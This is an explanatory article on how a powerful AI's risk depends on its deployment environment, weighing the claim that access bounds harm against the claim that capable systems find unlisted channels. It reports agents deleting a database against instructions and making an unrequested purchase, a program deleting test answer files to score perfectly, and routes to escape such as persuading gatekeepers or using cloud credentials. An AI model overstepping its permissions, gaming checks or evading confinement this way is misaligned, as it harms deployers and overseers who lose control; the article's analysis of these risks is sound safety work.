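# How the risk from a powerful AI depends on its deployment environment: access, reach and running time

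## What a deployment environment is, and what it might change

An AI system's deployment environment is what people use it for and the technical and institutional setting in which it runs. A language model is in one deployment environment when a hospital has it shorten old patient letters, and in another when a software firm lets it edit the firm's code and browse the web. Researchers disagree about how much of the danger from a capable AI system depends on its deployment environment. Some hold that a deployed system can do only what its access and the engineering around it allow. Others expect that a capable system, given enough time and reach, will find ways to act that its designers did not foresee.

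Much of this disagreement is about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the research for governments, says this would require a system with capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them in that way. People would also have to deploy it in a context where such systems "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". The words "or can gain" are important. If a system could never have more access than it had on its first day, its deployer could work out the worst case from a list of the things it connects to.

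### Models, systems and agents

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of a very large calculation, and parameters, which are numbers that developers tune during training until the calculation gives useful results. Its inputs and outputs can be text, images or sound. Developers turn a model into a product by adding other components, and the result is an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

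In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the terms "AI model" and "AI system" are most ambiguous at the boundary between them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and becomes a system once it has additional components, including an interface. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

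Two legal cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why it matters whether a problem lies in the model or in the application around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may still have been embedded in the model. Safety restrictions can likewise leave the model unchanged. For example, a deployer who removes a system's web browser limits what the system can access without altering the model's parameters.

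An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It acts through tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web browser, a store of notes that serves as memory, or a terminal that runs code. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. The model produces text, the scaffolding runs part of that text as a command, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Even a software agent's most consequential action therefore starts as text, and whether that text has any effect depends on what the scaffolding connects it to. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

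Unlike most tools, network access, the ability to exchange data with other computers, is open-ended, because every computer that responds may offer further tools. Its opposite is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Bengio and colleagues describe sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the external world *directly*, for instance by limiting its internet access or the files it can open. A sandboxed system can still have indirect effects, because someone usually reads what it writes and may act on it.

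### Capability, propensity and the environmental factors

A system's capability is what it can do under favourable conditions with enough resources, while its propensity is what it tends to do in the conditions it actually meets. A model may be able to write a persuasive lie but hardly ever do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduces benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). It reports that systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance when their propensities differed.

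Propensity depends by definition on conditions, so a change of environment can alter it even when the model stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models have begun to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that their outputs can differ between the two. A developer who finds good behaviour in a test environment has therefore measured the model's propensity in that environment, and has weaker evidence about its propensity in others.

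An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as a tool or a network connection. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. In a study for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a social media site. A system may have the technical access to read posts but lack permission to publish any. It may also be unable to use a permission to publish because it has no access to the site.

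A system that lacks an affordance has no channel for the action, but one that lacks a permission may still have the channel, because the restriction may be only a sentence in its instructions rather than a technical block. Stix and colleagues mention a system that deleted an entire database although its instructions told it not to modify the code, and a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both are out-of-scope actions, meaning actions directed at something outside what the operator sanctioned, whatever the system's intent. The harm was small and easy to contain, and Stix and colleagues do not count either case as loss of control. Still, a list of those systems' permissions would not have accurately described what they could do.

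The terminology is not settled, and one competing usage can mislead. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions that a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. An agent that loses its browser therefore loses a capability in that sense, whereas under the definitions above it loses an affordance and keeps a capability it cannot use. The difference matters for the dispute because the framework's usage makes the claim that environments limit capabilities true by definition, and therefore uninformative about risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's guidance for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, uses the other term more broadly. It groups affordances with contextual sources of risk such as the level of human oversight, the number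 of users and the security of the provider's infrastructure.

Bengio and colleagues take from Stix and colleagues a list of three features of an environment that bear on loss of control: criticality, access and permissions. Access corresponds to all of a system's affordances taken together. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes that the AI interacts with, and it is high for energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. How much a skill matters depends on where it is used. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of classification, which carries a different weight in health care or criminal justice than in entertainment recommendations. Criticality can also vary within one institution. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transliterates archival documents for an army with one that takes part in the same army's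 targeting, and they count only the second deployment as high-stakes.

The criticality of a setting mainly affects how bad a failure would be. Stix and colleagues note that malfunctions need not be more frequent in a high-stakes setting, but that they can spread further when the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. Access and permissions affect which failures can happen and how easily.

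### One model in three settings

Suppose that a company uses one model, with the same parameters throughout, in three ways.

In the first, the model summarises documents on a computer with no network connection. An employee gives it a folder, and it runs for ten minutes, writes two pages and stops. It can read the folder and produce text. Only the employee responds to it.

In the second, the model works for a day as a coding agent with internet access. It can read and change the files of a software project, run programs, consult websites and download other people's code. It is permitted to propose changes, but the company's engineers decide whether to adopt them. It takes a great many steps during the day, and nobody watches most of them.

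In the third, several copies of the model work together as agents for months, dividing up the work and passing results to one another. They hold cloud credentials, the digital keys for renting and configuring computers in a provider's data centres, so they can start new machines when they need them. According to Bengio and colleagues, access to cloud infrastructure offers opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or copying a model's parameters elsewhere.

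These settings differ in reach, which is everything in digital or physical space that a system can affect, directly or through other people and machines. The summariser's reach is narrow, but if the employee sends the two pages to a board that then closes a factory, the factory was within reach. The settings also differ in running time, which is how long a system acts, measured in hours, steps or attempts. Running time is not the same as the length of the tasks an agent can complete, a figure that often appears in discussions of agents. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour, they meant tasks that would take a human programmer that long. This figure measures difficulty, and an agent may finish such a task much faster, or run for far longer on a succession of easy tasks.

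Access, permissions, running time and the number of copies all increase together from the summariser to the group of agents. If the group turned out to be more dangerous than the summariser, the company could not tell from that alone which change was responsible, or which to reverse.

### The weak, strong and opposing claims

People who say "the environment matters" may mean different things. Risk is usually defined as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The *weak claim* is that the environment changes one or the other. It might make a system less likely to attempt an out-of-scope action, make an attempt less likely to take effect, or reduce the damage an attempt could do. The *strong claim* is that the environment sets a ceiling on harm, so that a system running there can't cause anything worse than a certain outcome, however capable it is. The *opposing claim* is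 that above some level of capability the environment hardly matters, because the system would obtain whatever it lacked.

Let *c* be the capability of a system, *E* its environment and *H* the harm from running the system. The probability that the harm exceeds some level *h* is P(*H* > *h* | *c*, *E*).

- Weak claim: for some *h*, this probability changes when *E* changes and *c* stays fixed.
- Strong claim: each *E* has a ceiling *h*\*(*E*), and the probability of exceeding it is zero, or small enough to neglect, for every *c*.
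- Opposing claim: there is a level *c*\* above which the probability is nearly the same in every *E*.

The last two claims should cover only environments where the system does useful work, because people want to know whether harm has a ceiling there. A computer that nobody switches on is also an environment, and it caps the harm from any program stored on it. If "every *E*" includes that computer, the opposing claim is false, but an advocate of the strong claim gains little by pointing to it.

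Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. Bengio and colleagues write that the likelihood and severity of loss of control depend heavily on where and how people deploy AI systems, even systems with worrying capabilities and propensities. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act similarly states that the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and it lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence those risks. Even someone who expects a future system to get past any restriction can accept this about today's systems.

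The strong claim appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template for what it calls a control argument, which has three premises: System X is capable of causing serious harm but is under restrictions that stop it from using those capabilities; nobody will modify it so that it can use them; and nobody will steal the model's weights, which are the bulk of its parameters. The template for an intrinsic argument instead starts from the premise that System X is not capable of serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used". The control argument doesn't need that premise, so it appeals to anyone who wants to deploy a very capable model. But two of its three premises are about what people will do after the engineers have finished, so the ceiling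 it puts on risk lasts only as long as those premises stay true.

On the other side, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with systems that might covertly pursue aims of their own, warns that as systems approach autonomy, it becomes hard to argue that they are safe because they lack affordances. A highly autonomous system could gain affordances its deployer never intended. This falls short of the opposing claim, because it leaves open how often such systems would gain affordances and how much restrictions would slow them down. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting affordances and permissions today, but they also think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them more, or get round the restrictions in ways nobody can now foresee.

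The dispute, then, is over the strong and the opposing claims, but both may be false. At any level of capability, taking the cloud credentials away from the group of agents might make a severe outcome a hundred times less likely without making it impossible. Evidence that a restriction cuts the number of incidents therefore supports the weak claim but does not establish a ceiling. If a system gets past one restriction, then the ceiling its deployer believed in was not there, but this does not show that restrictions make no difference.

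Among the company's settings, the strong claim is easiest to defend for the summariser, since a critic would have to rely heavily on what two pages of text can persuade an employee to do. Few people would claim there is a low ceiling on the risk when an AI has months to work and cloud credentials. The coding agent is harder to place because it has a bounded job and a list of permissions, but also internet access and a day to use it.

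## The argument that access and engineering bound the danger

A program that runs on a disconnected computer, and whose output nobody reads, is unlikely to harm anyone, however capable it is. Some researchers think that similar reasoning applies, with more work, to AI systems that people actually use. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system can do harm only along a causal path that leads from its outputs to the world.
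2. The environment determines which of these paths exist.
3. The people who design the environment can list the paths and narrow them.
4. The restrictions they impose hold for as long as the system acts.

Together these imply the strong claim, that the environment sets a ceiling on harm. If the designers know every path and their restrictions hold, nothing the system does can turn out worse than the worst outcome on the paths they left open. For an environment *E*, let Π(*E*) be the set of paths that remain, and let *h*(*p*) be the worst harm that could come about along a path *p*. The ceiling is then

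*h*\*(*E*) = max { *h*(*p*) : *p* in Π(*E*) }.

The system's capability, *c*, does not appear in this formula. A more capable system may use the remaining paths better and come closer to the ceiling, but it can't raise the ceiling. Most objections to the argument are reasons to put *c* back into the formula, because a capable system might find paths that its designers missed or reopen ones they closed.

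### Harm needs a path to the world

This premise is close to a truism, since a model's text has no effect until a program runs it or a person reads it. The effect may be direct, as when a command deletes a file, or indirect, as when a manager believes a forecast and cancels an order. The premise holds as long as "outputs" covers everything the computer does.

People disagree about when the paths begin to matter. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts objects to policies under which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or does more work on it. This procedure suits cars, because a faulty brake line hardly endangers the public until the car is on public roads. Korzekwa argues that an advanced AI system could gain influence outside its test environment while its developers are still training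 or testing it. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent defenders of the view that AI's dangers depend on context, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

Korzekwa's objection does not refute the premise, since a system in training also needs a way to affect the outside world, perhaps through the laboratory's network or staff. But it does mean that more environments need restrictions. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside critical national infrastructure and the military. In this sense, a developer that lets an unreleased model write its research code has already deployed it, and restrictions that start at release come too late. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety may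 still be part of a good approach.

### The environment determines which paths exist

Narayanan and Kapoor argued for this premise in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. In one of their examples, a phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it, so a developer could reliably prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Most of the questions that someone building a biological weapon would ask concern synthetic biology in general, and the hardest steps, such as obtaining materials and keeping cell cultures alive, take place in a laboratory. A model that refused to write anything false could still help with disinformation, because someone else could put its accurate summaries in a misleading context.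 The essay cites research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false information did.

They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email scanners and blacklists of web addresses.

The examples show convincingly that the same text can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. They are weaker evidence for an upper limit on the danger, because in all of them the attacker chooses the setting. A company can disconnect its own summariser from the network, but it can't disconnect a copy of the model that a criminal runs at home. Only email providers, laboratory suppliers and social media platforms can then restrict the attacker, and they control only the later steps towards harm. Narayanan and Kapoor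 also say that their essay is mainly about misuse, and that the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents.

They allow a few exceptions even for misuse. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to produce it. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented.

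A more general reply is that safety is sometimes a model property, at least in the sense that changing the model is sometimes the best way to prevent a harm. A model that can't write working software can't write a computer virus, whichever company deploys it. And once a developer has published a model's parameters, it has little control over the environments in which people run the model.

This reply is right, and the premise is easy to misread without it. The environment determines which paths to harm exist, but the system's capability determines which of them it can use. A connection to a bank's payment system is a path for any program, but a program that can't produce a valid payment order can't use it. The ceiling on harm is the same for weak and strong systems, because it depends on the worst path that exists, even if today's model can't use that path. The probability of harm, however,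 can differ enormously. A company that replaces its model with a better one and changes nothing else may therefore see its risk rise sharply, even though the ceiling stays the same.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to loss of control. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. As they reconstruct the worry, increasing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and this power leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can block the step from capability to power, so they concentrate on alignment, which here means ensuring that even a very powerful system doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they want instead to prevent capable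 systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

In their later guide, they add that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external, so that the system can't overcome them by improving its own technical design. For instance, if the company's coding agent rewrote its own software to reason twice as well, it still wouldn't have the password to the company's bank account.

Their main illustration is that modern humans differ little from their distant ancestors in biology but have vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. This supports the distinction between capability and power, but it is awkward for the argument that access limits power. Early humans made their own tools from what was within reach, over a very long time. If an AI system could do something similar, the tools its deployer gave it would be only its starting point.

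### Support from safety engineering

Engineers who assess aircraft, cars and medical devices judged safety in context long before language models existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. An engineer could not tell which precautions it needed by examining the robot alone. In the care home it would be in close contact with frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk would mostly be maintenance staff, and the most important precaution might be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

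The engineer Nancy Leveson has developed this outlook into a general theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of its parts. It describes a system as a control structure, in which a controller (a person, an organisation or a program) acts on a process, receives feedback about its state, and has to keep it within certain limits. An accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce these limits, which can happen even if no component breaks.

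Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's theory to AI using STPA, a hazard analysis method based on it. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure. Next, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions and works out how they might come about.

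The engineers are the controller of the company's coding agent because they decide which of its changes to adopt, and their feedback is what they see of its work. Suppose the agent produces changes faster than the engineers can read them, so they start to rely on its summaries. The agent works as its developers trained it to, the approval software works, and the engineers follow the company's procedure, but they may still adopt a harmful change because their understanding of the project is no longer accurate. Improving one component might not help. The company would have to change how the components work together, perhaps by limiting the number of changes per day.

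Leveson's approach supports the premise that danger depends on the environment, but it makes the designers' task harder, because a path that arises from the interaction of several components will not appear on an inventory of components. In their AI study, Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple control structure. They leave systems with multiple agents, or with AI that modifies its own training or architecture, for future work, so their analysis does not cover the company's group of agents. They do not try to address alignment, and they regard it as an open question whether their framework could apply to AI with general human-level abilities.

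### Designers can list the paths and narrow them

Stix and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on deployment contexts, affordances and permissions before they try to define dangerous levels of capability. Many AI companies promise extra precautions when a system reaches a certain level of skill, called a capability threshold. But researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let a system cause loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. They dispute, for example, whether a system would need to be able to copy itself. Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous in combination.

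The thresholds that companies had published by November 2025 differed in what they measured as well as in level. One of Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A comparable one at Google DeepMind depended on whether people had used a system to speed up AI progress substantially. Stix and colleagues note that such thresholds are not framed in terms of loss of control.

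An operator can list a system's tools today and remove some of them. This is a good practical reason to begin with access, but it is not evidence that access limits the harm. Stix and colleagues say their framework complements research on capabilities and largely avoids the uncertainty about them.

Its central rule is the principle of least privilege from computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. Under this principle, each user or program should have only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to ask whether the task needs each affordance. If it does, the deployer should consider every action the affordance could enable and use permissions to restrict the harmful ones. The deployer should also weigh the benefits of each permission against the human oversight it removes, and repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

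The company has little to do for the summariser. The summariser needs to read certain letters, so the company can give it copies of those instead of the whole folder.

Limiting the coding agent takes more thought because it uses the internet to read documentation and download other people's code. The company could keep approved copies of both on an internal server and cut the connection. If this made the agent much less useful, the company could instead allow downloads from a short list of sites and block everything else. The agent has to run programs to test them, but it can do so in a sandbox that contains no real customer data. It needs the files of only one project. It can keep its permission to propose changes, with the engineers still deciding which to adopt. If a typical task takes an hour, a session doesn't need to last all day.

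One important path to harm remains even with these safeguards. The agent proposes a change, an engineer accepts it, and the company ships it to every customer. The company can't close this path, because proposing changes is the agent's job. If the customers include hospitals, the worst outcome involves hospitals, however few tools the agent has. Least privilege can remove the paths that a task doesn't need, but it can't reduce the worst possible harm below what the task itself makes possible.

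For the group of agents, the company could cap spending on its cloud account, allow only certain kinds of machine and make the credentials expire each night. Dividing access among the copies is harder. One copy might be allowed to read customer records but not send messages, while another might be allowed to send messages but not read the records. If the two exchange notes, they can together send out the contents of the records, which neither could do alone. The company would have to work out what the group should be allowed to do, as well as each member.

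### Whether a list can be complete

Designers can follow the advice to consider every action an affordance could enable for a tool that opens one folder, but not for an open internet connection or a terminal that runs any code. A defender of the argument can best answer that designers should list what the system may do and block the rest, as the company does with its approved sites. The designers then don't have to list every danger, only the permissions they grant, and that list is finite. But a permitted action may still have effects they didn't expect, or the system may have a channel they didn't know about.

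Certain car safety standards let engineers analyse a component separately from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a case involving a flat electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, use a single motor on the rear axle with one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, so a complete list is much more plausible for a single deployment than for the model in general.

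K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that people could get very advanced capabilities from a collection of AI services instead of a single agent with long-term goals. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, would receive a document and a fixed amount of computing power, return the translation and stop. It would have no continuing project for which extra access might be useful.

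The summariser already fits this description. Each copy in the group of agents might also fit it, but the group as a whole does not. When one service's output sets the next one's task, a chain of ten-minute jobs can go on for months, and its combined resources can be large. Drexler's proposal limits the danger only if somebody also sets bounds on the whole collection.

### The restrictions hold while the system acts

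Engineers have many ways to keep restrictions in force. Narayanan and Kapoor mention fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. They also favour monitoring, periodic audits and designs that make actions reversible. They are less supportive of requiring human approval for every action, because this removes much of the benefit of automation. They expect that in most cases the reviewer would end up approving actions without proper scrutiny, or a less safe competitor would win. In their guide they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

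Several restrictions can fail together even when nobody is trying to defeat them. McDermid and colleagues explain that safety engineers add redundancy so that no single fault causes an accident, but also look for common causes, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, that could disable several safeguards at once. Suppose three restrictions each fail in one in a hundred deployments. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one in a million. If someone also makes a configuration mistake that switches off all three in one in a thousand deployments, the probability that all three fail rises to slightly more than one in a thousand, about a thousand times higher. A deployer who calls the remaining risk negligible therefore needs evidence about common causes as well as about each restriction.

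Unlike a flood, a capable AI system may change its behaviour in response to the restrictions it meets. Korzekwa points out that the usual case for catastrophic risk assumes a system that seeks more influence than people have granted it. Granting influence only to systems that have passed a safety test does not address this, particularly if a system's behaviour during testing does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards.

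Korzekwa also doubts that a system would need great capability to get out of a data centre. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within a day, and such programs need no high-level decision-making. This suggests that a system could spread beyond its intended setting without being superintelligent. But it is also evidence that the environment matters, because such a simple program could spread only through machines that were already vulnerable to it.

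People are part of the environment too, and a system might persuade them to relax a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise one study of AI persuasion because its participants were asked to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus to charity, or nothing at all. This is a reasonable criticism of the evidence for superhuman persuasion, but it is not evidence that AI will lack this ability.

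Their case depends heavily on this prediction. They write that control is much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than humans assisted by AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. Their argument therefore allows capability to rise without limit as long as the defenders' abilities rise with it. The strong claim covers every level of capability, so it also needs a bound on the danger from a system far more capable than its defenders, which their argument does not establish. Stix and colleagues are more cautious still, and expect growing pressure to give systems wider access, eventually leading to what they call a "state of vulnerability".

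The weak claim survives all these objections because it allows for imperfect restrictions. The strong claim requires the designers' list to be complete, at least for harms above the proposed ceiling, and the restrictions to hold against a system of any capability. The premises that harm needs a path and that the environment determines the paths support neither requirement, because both premises would still be true if the environment had an open path that nobody had noticed.

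## The argument that a capable system finds unexpected routes

The counter-argument starts from the possibility that an environment has an open path nobody noticed. It has four premises:

1. A real environment has more channels than its designers list.
2. Searching for ways to reach a goal uncovers some of the unlisted channels, and a more capable system searches better.
3. One channel is enough.
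4. Designers cannot learn of every channel beforehand by testing with weaker systems.

If these are true of some environment, and an unlisted channel there leads to a harm above the supposed ceiling, the strong claim is false for that environment. The opposing claim requires much more, because it holds only if every environment where a system does useful work contains such a channel and a sufficiently capable system is almost certain to find it.

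### Channels missing from the list

Some of the clearest examples come from electronics. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes how a program designed a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was made of small cells that a computer could reconfigure, and the program used 100 of them in one corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours supplied its input. The circuit had to put out one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and a different one for a 10 kHz tone. Many people thought this impossible because the circuit had no clock or other timing component, and a signal crossed each cell in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the tones lasted roughly a hundred thousand times longer.

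The program began with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, applied ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between one tone and the other. It kept the best string unchanged for the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and randomly altering earlier strings, favoring those with high scores. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. From about generation 4,100, the best circuit did it perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

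Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the wires showed that about half of them could be connected to the output. A second program held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no damage. This left 32 cells that mattered, including a few with no wired path to the output. Holding one of those few constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit needed some connections that were missing from the wiring diagram, although the diagram listed every intended connection.

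*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings steadily back and forth, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating stably. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and circuits in earlier experiments had worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in.

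Bird and Layzell argue that nobody could have found the radio in a simulation, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the world they think are relevant. A designer who works from a network diagram has the same difficulty. *Rich domain*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a setting "rich" when people can't search all of its best strategies and can't easily use its known rules to rule out an outcome. The entry places noughts and crosses on paper at one end of a spectrum, and the internet and the physical world near the other.

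These experiments are good evidence for the first premise, but for an unusual kind of environment. The search could rewire the hardware itself, which an AI system that produces text normally can't do. Both papers also explain that the researchers had dropped the usual rules of circuit design. Engineers ordinarily divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand the result, which also makes stray physical effects much less important. Finally, the radio let the laboratory affect the circuit, whereas the dispute about AI is mostly about how a system could affect its surroundings.

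In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats "boxing", the confinement of an AI system, as a way of limiting what the system can do, in contrast to methods that shape its goals. John Danaher explains in an account for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that physical boxing means removing robotic arms and anything else that would let the system act outside a specified set of controls. But a processor can give off radio signals, so the box would also need shielding, perhaps a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The argument's first premise is about outward channels that, unlike this one, nobody has thought of.

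Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the most important channel is one that designers leave open on purpose. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they grant that a computer buried in concrete would be safe, but it would also be useless. They then consider an AI that may talk to one person, Alice, who is to build new technology from its advice. If the technology is beyond anything humans could invent, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can act in the physical world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people lose the safety as soon as they let the system affect the world enough to be useful.

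This argument is convincing in Alice's case, because nobody can check the plans she carries out. It is less convincing for the summariser, because an employee can compare its two pages with the original letters. Useful tasks differ in how much the user has to trust the answer. Some answers, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can check, are hard to find but easy to verify. The argument therefore shows that the most ambitious uses of AI come with a wide channel, but not that every useful channel is wide enough for a catastrophe.

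*Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines the in-between case of an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and notes that the answers might themselves be dangerous and that owners could use them selfishly. Yudkowsky once bet that he could play an AI in a private chat and persuade the other player, the gatekeeper, to let him out, and he won $20. The bet shows that one person was wrong about what would persuade them. It is weak evidence about a trained gatekeeper and an AI, because both players were human and the gatekeeper was guarding nothing valuable.

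### How a search uncovers them

The electronics experiments are part of digital evolution, a field in which a program varies and selects candidate designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers.

A tool called GenProg repaired faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. It scored each program by how closely its output matched ideal answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and because of the way the researchers had written the test, every candidate then got full marks. The researchers had thought only about the output a program would produce, and had not considered that a program could affect the test.

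In another case, Ecarlat and colleagues evolved ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting that the arm could then only push the box clumsily. The search still found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box. The researchers had tried to remove an affordance, but they had switched off only the command for gripping, and gripping was still physically possible.

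These searches only selected for higher scores, and nothing in GenProg was trying to deceive anyone. The second premise therefore covers more than hostile machines, since a system can use an unlisted channel merely because it is the easiest way to a high score. But the cases are little evidence of whether an AI system would look for cloud credentials or money, which depends on its propensities, and the harm they did was mostly lost research time. They also can't show how common such surprises are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

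A blind search also needs partial credit, so that small improvements can accumulate. Thompson's earlier experiments failed when the score registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and Layzell's early attempts failed until he rewarded noise. This need favours the designers, because many security boundaries give no partial credit. For example, a nearly correct password fails just as a completely wrong one does.

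A more capable system needs less partial credit, because it can reason about what is likely to work before it tries anything. This is the main reason to believe the second half of the premise, that capability improves the search. The evolution experiments can't test that claim, because they don't compare weaker searchers with stronger ones. The usual support for it is historical. *Strong uncontainability*, another entry in the same reference work, gives the hypothetical example of asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest a cold location or a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even if someone showed them the blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that they don't know.

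*Rich domain* refers to a well-known story that makes a similar point, with humanity in the role of the AI. Beings in another universe send humans a small picture every ten years. The humans are cleverer than the senders and live vastly faster, so they work out much of the senders' physics from a few pictures and eventually act in the senders' world before anyone there suspects them. All of this takes three days by the senders' clocks. The story helps readers imagine what a large difference in speed would mean, but it is weak evidence because its author decided how much the pictures revealed and how careless the senders would be.

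A system can also surprise its designers without being more capable than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system could be less competent than humans overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options people handle badly. GenProg is a good example.

### Why one channel is enough

Suppose that an environment has *m* unlisted channels, and that during one deployment the system finds each of them with probability *q*, independently of the rest. It misses a particular channel with probability 1 − *q* and misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. So

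P(it finds at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

| Unlisted channels | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| *m* = 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| *m* = 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

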